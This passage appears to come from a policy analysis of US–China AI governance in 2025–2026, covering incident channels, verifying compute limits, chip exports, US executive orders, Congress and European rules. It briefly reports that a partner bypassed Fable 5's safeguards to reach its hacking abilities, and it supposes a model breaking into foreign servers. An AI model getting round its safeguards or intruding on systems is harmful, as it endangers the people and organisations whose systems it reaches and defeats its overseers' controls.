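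The wording leaves much open, including whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole, a question raised in Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The new understanding is broader but much less definite than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

On 20 November Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The day before, he had said that the United States opposed anything that would control or stifle AI.

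The two governments set the second meeting for 27 November, according to UDN's report from Taiwan, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether the meeting took place.

The incident channel is the most concrete result so far, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The two governments would also have to define a serious incident. California's definition would be too narrow, because an American model could break into a Chinese company's servers without meeting it. The channel would need a lower threshold, such as any unauthorised access to foreign systems.

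### What China might agree to next

Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, separates harm that stays within a country from harm that crosses borders. A faulty self-driving car in Shenzhen is China's problem, but a model that helps people design pathogens endangers everyone. For harm that crosses borders, he proposes sharing incident reports and holding joint exercises in which researchers try to misuse advanced models. Castro works for an American think tank, and the state-owned China Daily published his article, which suggests the idea is at least acceptable to discuss in China.

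Sheehan proposes that the US and China each make their own AI safer out of self-interest and tell each other how they test for dangerous abilities. Some of this knowledge could help a rival build better models. He would accept that if a technique improved safety much more than capability, for example by making a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. Since nobody can measure safety that precisely, officials would have to judge each technique, and they would probably disagree about close cases.

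Abiri suggested in the Chinese outlet Caixin in November that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. This fits what Bessent said he expected, and both countries already test models before release. They could agree on a list of dangers to test for without agreeing on political content or on what officials should do with a model that fails.

Limits on abilities that armed forces want would be much harder to agree on. As Werbach argues, neither the US nor China is likely to give up AI that finds unknown software flaws. The two governments might still agree to keep such models from the public while using them in secret themselves.

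### What verification would have to show

Verification means checking that the other country is keeping its promise. How difficult that is depends on the promise.

| Promise | What inspectors would have to establish |
|---|---|
| Test models before release | The developer ran the agreed tests on the model it released |
| Keep training runs below a limit | Where large numbers of chips are, and what they are computing |
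| Limit automated AI research | Which computing serves customers, and which helps build the next model |
| Keep humans in charge of military decisions | Whether a person had the time and information to refuse |

American officials can already check part of the first promise without China's help. CAISI downloads Chinese open-weight models and tests them on its own servers. Chinese officials can't do the same with the best American models, whose weights are private, so they would need access that American companies may not want to give. If Chinese developers also keep their best models private, CAISI will lose this advantage.

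In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) expect the US and China to track the use of computing power under any limits on training. Finding the large data centres is easier than learning what the chips are doing without exposing the model or customers' data.

Inspectors wouldn't have to account for every chip. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example could train a model at California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. If the owner secretly diverted 10% of them, the same run would take about four months, and with 1% it would take more than three years. Inspections that could account for 99% of the computing would therefore be useful against runs of that size, but inspections that could account for only 90% could miss a run completed in about four months. Better training methods would shorten these times.

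IFP wants CAISI and industry to form a consortium to develop such methods, set up test equipment and coordinate the construction of one fully verifiable data centre. It also wants American intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor foreign computing without permission. Because these methods still need development, officials probably could not rely on them in a treaty today.

Brundage and Werner take the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as a model. American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site to test whether their instruments could verify a treaty. Something similar for AI would be fairly cheap. Each country could run a mixture of training and ordinary customer requests in a test data centre, and the other's inspectors could try to tell them apart. Both countries would learn whether a limit was enforceable without having to accept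 one first.

Until then, officials can learn a little from talks. Sheehan argues that they can often tell from a detailed conversation whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. This helps predict what a government will do, but a government can understand a danger well and still accept it.

### Whether a larger lead helps in negotiations

IFP argues that extending the American lead would give the United States time and leverage. Anthropic expects talks to go best when America is far ahead. Bessent calls the lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關*. A country that is behind has more to fear from an unrestricted race, so it should be more willing to accept limits.

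Brundage and Werner warn that if Chinese leaders come to see American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's rule, they may skip safety precautions, merge their AI companies into one national project or even go to war. They would have little reason to spend time on a safety agreement while they believed they could lose power by falling further behind.

Which effect is stronger probably depends on how the agreement would affect the gap. If both countries had to stop where they were, China would have to accept its current disadvantage for as long as the agreement lasted, which would be easier if it were six months behind than if it were two years behind. A common ceiling would appeal more to a country far behind, because it could keep advancing until it reached the ceiling. But the United States would then give up its whole advantage, and the larger that advantage was, the less willing Congress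 would be to ratify the agreement.

The Cold War offers some support for negotiating when the gap is small. The Soviet Union signed the first SALT agreement in 1972, after it had roughly caught up with the United States in missiles. One case can't settle the question, particularly since AI may improve much faster than missiles did.

The size of the US lead should matter less for the milder agreements now under discussion. A shared alert channel or a joint list of dangerous abilities doesn't change that lead, and both countries benefit from keeping such abilities away from criminals. China agreed to the alert channel when most estimates put it four to eight months behind, so that agreement evidently didn't require a two-year American lead.

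The United States could use chips as leverage by offering them to China in exchange for promises about safety. Sheehan thinks it should refuse to make that trade, because a government that acts only as a concession will do safety work badly. This argument is persuasive for safety research, which depends on people trying hard, but less so for a limit on training runs, because inspectors could check a reluctant country's chips just as well as a willing one's.

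The offer may also be worth less than it used to be. Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy under licence, while China builds its own supply. Letting them buy more would therefore gain the United States little. Selling better chips might gain it more but would also help Chinese developers catch up, and Trump said after the summit that he wanted to sell China only older chips.

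## How competition with China has shaped American AI policy

Presidents Biden and Trump both wanted the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, but they disagreed about whether rules for developers would help. The table lists the main federal decisions since 2023.

| Date | Decision | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden's executive order | Developers of the largest models must report safety tests |
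| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | The reporting duty ends |
| July 2025 | Senate vote on a ten-year ban on state AI laws | States remain free to regulate |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Lighter federal rules, more data centres and exports |
| December 2025 | Order against state AI laws | Federal lawyers are to challenge the laws in court |
| June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Developers may submit models for government review |
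| June 2026 | Commerce Department restriction | Anthropic shuts off two models for almost three weeks |
| September 2026 | White House accord | Companies promise audits, with no legal penalty |

### From Biden's order to the Action Plan

Biden combined rules for AI developers with limits on exports to China. His administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later, in the same month as his executive order on AI. The order used the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilising industry for national defence, to make developers report their safety tests, as Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026) recounts. A national security memorandum that Biden signed in October 2024 treated leading in AI and making it safe as parts of one policy, which was close to the view that a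 lead and oversight are compatible.

In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order, which they said hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later signed another order with the stated aim of sustaining America's global dominance in AI. Sacks then cited DeepSeek's success to defend the revocation, but it can't have been the original reason, because DeepSeek alarmed investors only a week after Trump had acted. The rivalry with China mainly added an argument for something Trump had already decided to do.

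The AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, called for fewer federal rules and faster approval of data centres, and told agencies to consider how strictly a state regulates AI when awarding funding. An order Trump signed the same day set the goal of having American "technologies, standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide, according to George Mason University's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (2025). But the Action Plan also asked CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks, and it supported research into how models work and how to control them.

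### Congress declines to override the states

In May 2025 the House passed a tax and spending bill with a clause that would have banned most state AI laws for ten years. Supporters said a patchwork of state laws would help China. The Senate removed the clause on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Opposition to the ban was weaker than that margin implies, because even Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to keep it, voted to remove it after a compromise with a fellow Republican collapsed. But Cruz had needed the compromise because Republican governors and several Republican senators wanted states to keep protecting children and consumers, and the China argument did not persuade them otherwise.

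Republican leaders tried that autumn to put a similar override into the annual defence bill, and failed again. Trump then issued his December 2025 order, which directed federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws and made some federal funding depend on whether states complied. The order exempted state laws on child safety, data centres and the states' own purchases of AI. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the order was much weaker than the ban Congress had refused to pass. California's disclosure law took effect on schedule three weeks later, and New York's governor signed the final version of her state's law in March.

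The president, his advisers and several leading companies argued that an override would help the United States compete with China, but Congress did not pass one.

### The order Trump called off

The China argument seems to have had its clearest effect on a federal decision in May 2026. The ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview to find software flaws had alarmed banks and security officials, and the White House drafted an order inviting developers to submit their most capable models for pre-release testing. Broadband Breakfast, citing the New York Times, reports that developers would have handed over the models 14 to 90 days before release.

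Trump called off the 21 May signing ceremony for an executive order on AI about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. He said he did not want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead", meaning the US lead over China and everyone else (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

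Sacks had phoned Trump that morning, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Earlier in the week he had reportedly said he would not oppose the voluntary tests. He then told Trump that the tests could work as a licence in practice and that a later administration might easily make them compulsory, Fortune (2026) reports. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to Trump in the hours before he cancelled the ceremony, according to Axios's *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). One of Axios's sources said Trump "just hates regulation". Competition with China may therefore have been Trump's reason for cancelling, or a convenient justification for a dislike of regulation he already had.

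Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. A source told Axios that Sacks had secured a shorter review of up to 30 days, and that he and another official had pushed for the clause stating that the order does not authorise compulsory licences (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). But Frazier and Rozenshtein had already found that clause in a leaked draft of the cancelled version, so the main visible concession to speed was cutting the maximum review from 90 days to 30.

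Even a 90-day review would not necessarily have reduced the US lead in research, because a developer could decline to take part or train its next model while it waited.

The signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), attributes American leadership partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Yet the order gave the government a larger role than it had before. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to be covered.

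The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift in US policy from safety to security against threats such as cyberattacks. Under Biden's executive order, safety included making AI follow human values. The report also warns that reviews could miss dangers if they are too short or a major developer declines to take part.

### The Commerce Department stops two models

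On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any power to license AI models, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the company shut both models off for everyone because the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the ban the first known use of export controls of this kind.

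Fable 5 was a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use. The government acted after a partner found a way to bypass those safeguards and reach the model's hacking abilities. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon. Anthropic replied that the method worked only in a narrow case and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce similar results. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a transparent and fair process.

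The department lifted the restriction on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his staff had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". So the federal government had in effect approved a commercial model without the deadlines or grounds for appeal that a licensing law might contain.

It is hard to tell how much China had to do with this. Export controls are a natural way to restrict a model that helps foreign spies break into computers, but the department gave Anthropic no details of its concern. The administration was also in a dispute with the company. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after it refused to let the Pentagon use them for every lawful purpose. Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy for Trump, said he couldn't tell whether the ban was an attack on Anthropic or an extreme form of national security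 hawkishness.

The ban had obvious faults as a way to protect a lead. Unlike any disclosure law, it kept Anthropic's foreign researchers away from the company's best models. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, expected Chinese-born researchers at American companies to go home because of it. It also cut off customers in allied countries while the same administration wanted to sell advanced chips to China, as Ball pointed out.

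The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners that the government approved. OpenAI said it didn't think this kind of process should become "the long-term default". Two weeks before the Anthropic ban, Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned that without a settled procedure, officials would still intervene in AI releases, but case by case and without stable rules. The events of June support their warning, since the government interfered even though fear of slowing American developers had kept the formal procedure weak.

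### From the slowdown call to the accord

The attack on Hugging Face in July and Amodei's call for a slowdown in September put Trump under new pressure. The day after Amodei's essay, Trump said that winning the competition would itself help deal with AI's risks, and he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Speaker Johnson wanted to hold one big meeting with the industry's leaders.

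Sixteen days later, six of those leaders signed the White House accord on audits and internal controls. AP notes that the accord left room for later regulation. A voluntary agreement was convenient for a president who wanted to respond to public concern without slowing any developer.

### How the rivalry enters policy

Cruz titled his hearing "Winning the AI Race", which encouraged senators to judge each proposed rule first by whether it might hold the United States back. But witnesses can also use competition with China to argue for safety. Jack Clark, for example, argued for testing when he testified to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which exists because of the rivalry.

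Companies lobbying for opposing AI policies appeal to the same national interest. OpenAI and Google cited competition with China when they asked for relief from state laws, and Anthropic cites it when it asks for chip controls. Nvidia opposed the Gain AI Act, a 2025 bill that would have let American companies buy advanced chips before Chinese ones could. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Jim Banks, the bill's sponsor, says Nvidia spent $5 million lobbying against it and called it detrimental to the United States. With the White House's support, Nvidia kept the measure out of that year's defence bill.

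In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. It promised to oppose policies that would let China gain the advantage in AI. In 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. Nobody knows how many votes in Congress either group changed, but a legislator who sponsors an AI bill now has to expect that one of them may spend heavily in the next election.

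**Agency mandates.** In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new duties included assessing rival countries' AI as well as American models. The work on rivals' AI probably helped the agency survive under an administration that disliked the word "safety", and it is why the government can now measure how far Chinese models trail American ones. But if officials justify a testing agency by competition with China, they may find it harder to get money to test for dangers unrelated to China.

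Security agencies that expect to fight in cyberspace want early access to the best models. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directs them to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) cites reports that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the NSA to work on offensive hacking, presumably against China and Iran.

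This interest gives oversight some powerful supporters, since an agency needs to test a model before relying on it. It also complicates oversight, because the NSA would be testing for a dangerous ability it hopes to use as a weapon. The agency might assess a model's hacking ability accurately and still be reluctant to recommend that the developer remove it.

### Selling chips to the rival

The administration has agreed to let China buy advanced chips, which Chinese developers lack most, so protecting the lead was probably not its overriding aim. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier limits. It reversed this decision in July, during trade negotiations with Beijing, and later arranged to take 15% of the revenue. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, it agreed to let approved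 Chinese customers buy the much more powerful H200.

Lau and colleagues report from licensing records that the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. That is almost nine times the 100,000 chips that could train a model at California's threshold in twelve days. The buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. On 21 May, Trump called off a voluntary testing programme because it might get in the way of the US lead over China.

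The sales make more sense as part of a competition for world market share. Keeping Chinese developers on American chips, as Huang wants, would protect America's share but somewhat weaken its lead in models. The export order of July 2025 also aimed to spread American technology, although it referred to strengthening ties with allies.

But an official who accepts that trade has decided that something else is worth losing months of the lead. The same official would be inconsistent to reject a safety test only because it might shorten the lead by a few weeks, and would have to argue that the test brings less benefit than the sales do.

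The H200 decision did little for Chinese developers. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, partly because Beijing discouraged the purchases, and Nvidia later stopped selling the H200 to China. Eastland reports that Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. The episode is better evidence of the administration's priorities than of the size of the US lead, since officials offered the H200 before they knew China would mostly decline it.

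### What moved policy in 2026

The main federal steps of 2026 followed events at American companies. Mythos led to the June order, a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards led to the Commerce restriction, and the accord came after the attack on Hugging Face. China's progress had no such visible effect. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, some commentators said the US had lost its lead and Sacks again argued for lighter rules, but two months later the government agreed to more safeguards.

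The rivalry seems to have influenced the form of these measures more than whether the government acted at all. The June order and the accord were both voluntary, and Trump cited the US lead over China as his reason for resisting anything stronger. But his general dislike of regulation could explain this equally well, and AP reports that he also values AI companies for what they do for the stock market.

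Public opinion was moving in the opposite direction from Trump's. In the spring of 2025, Gallup had found that 80% of Americans wanted the government to prioritize keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if this meant developing AI more slowly. Another 9% wanted it to prioritize developing AI as quickly as possible instead, even if this meant fewer such rules. Large majorities of both Democrats and Republicans preferred the rules.

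This is strong evidence that Americans don't value speed for its own sake. But neither option mentioned China, and "data security" may have appealed to people who were thinking of their bank details rather than frontier models. A fairer test of the speed-first argument would ask people whether they would keep the rules if doing so might let China take the lead, and some would probably change their answer.

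In a September 2026 poll by AP and the research group NORC, 64% said AI had been developing "too fast", but the question involved no trade-off. A November exit poll found that 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. Because the question combined the two subjects, that figure includes people angry about electricity bills or a building site near their home. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. Legislators can conclude from these results that AI matters to voters, but not that voters want audits of frontier developers.

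Trump's supporters disagree about AI policy. A few days before he cancelled the May signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 others from his movement urged him to make testing of advanced models mandatory. They distrust Silicon Valley and evidently did not think the US had to trust it in order to beat China.

### Europe and Britain

Other governments have also held back on AI rules, so competition with China may not be the only reason for American restraint. The European Union's duties for "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026. A law that took effect in July postponed most of them to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028.

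The EU postponed its high-risk AI rules partly because it feared falling behind the United States and China. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report warned that Europe was losing ground in technology, had called for a pause on those rules. The European Commission also had a practical reason, because the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready. The postponement did not cover the EU's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which had begun in August 2025, though a government worried mainly about losing a race at the frontier would have relaxed those duties first.

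Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models when it won the 2024 election. The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 still listed no frontier AI bill. Ministers reportedly delayed the bill in early 2025 because they wanted to stay aligned with Trump's administration and feared driving AI companies away.

Both fears involve competition, but neither is about China overtaking Britain, which was well behind both the United States and China. A British law would mostly bind American companies, so Britain's decision depended a good deal on Washington's. If American officials hold back from regulating because of China, and their allies hold back because of America, then the China argument has influenced policy beyond those two countries. The British evidence fits this, though a wish for investment would also have led Britain to hold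 back.

### The new Congress

In November 2026 Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, and they take control in January. One of the new House members is Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53. Lau and colleagues report that House members of both parties have already formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which aims to curb AI's dangers without sacrificing American leadership.

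Before then, the outgoing Congress is likely to vote on chip export controls. By early December leaders of both parties had agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, and the last committee chairman whose approval they needed had agreed. Senator Elizabeth Warren said the bills would ban sending chips or chipmaking equipment to China and require exported chips to be tagged so that officials can tell which country they reach.

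*US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the first of these, the AI Overwatch Act, originally gave Congress 30 days to block certain export licences, and that a House committee approved it 42 to 2 in January. A later version would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips and remote access to them. Congress is therefore using the rivalry with China to restrict an American industry, against the wishes of the industry's largest company.

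A scandal at Nvidia made this easier. Huang resigned on 12 November after reports about his relationship with a former data-centre executive whom American intelligence officials considered a Chinese asset. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump intervened. Lau and colleagues write that his return added momentum to the bills. The China argument does not explain the result by itself, because the same argument had not been enough a year earlier, when Nvidia defeated the Gain AI Act.

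Members agree much less about rules for developers, and least of all about preemption. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. At a debate on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a proposed three-year federal override because three years is "a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who leads a technology industry association, wanted one national standard because of the cost of conflicting state rules. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia was not confident of a comprehensive law within a year and that a privacy advocate on the panel didn't expect one either.

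Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans to pass one. Trump could also veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted and none of their own defected, Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and at most 31 in the House. Trump has not said he would veto every AI bill, and he might accept mild audits that resemble the accord he signed. He would be more likely to object that a bill threatened the US lead if it let officials stop a release.

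The chip controls are better protected because they are in the defence bill, which also contains a pay rise for the armed forces. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. When Trump vetoed that year's bill in December 2020, Congress overrode him within ten days. Supporters of audits or incident reporting could try to add those requirements to the defence bill next year, but they would first have to persuade enough Republicans that oversight belongs in a bill about national defence.
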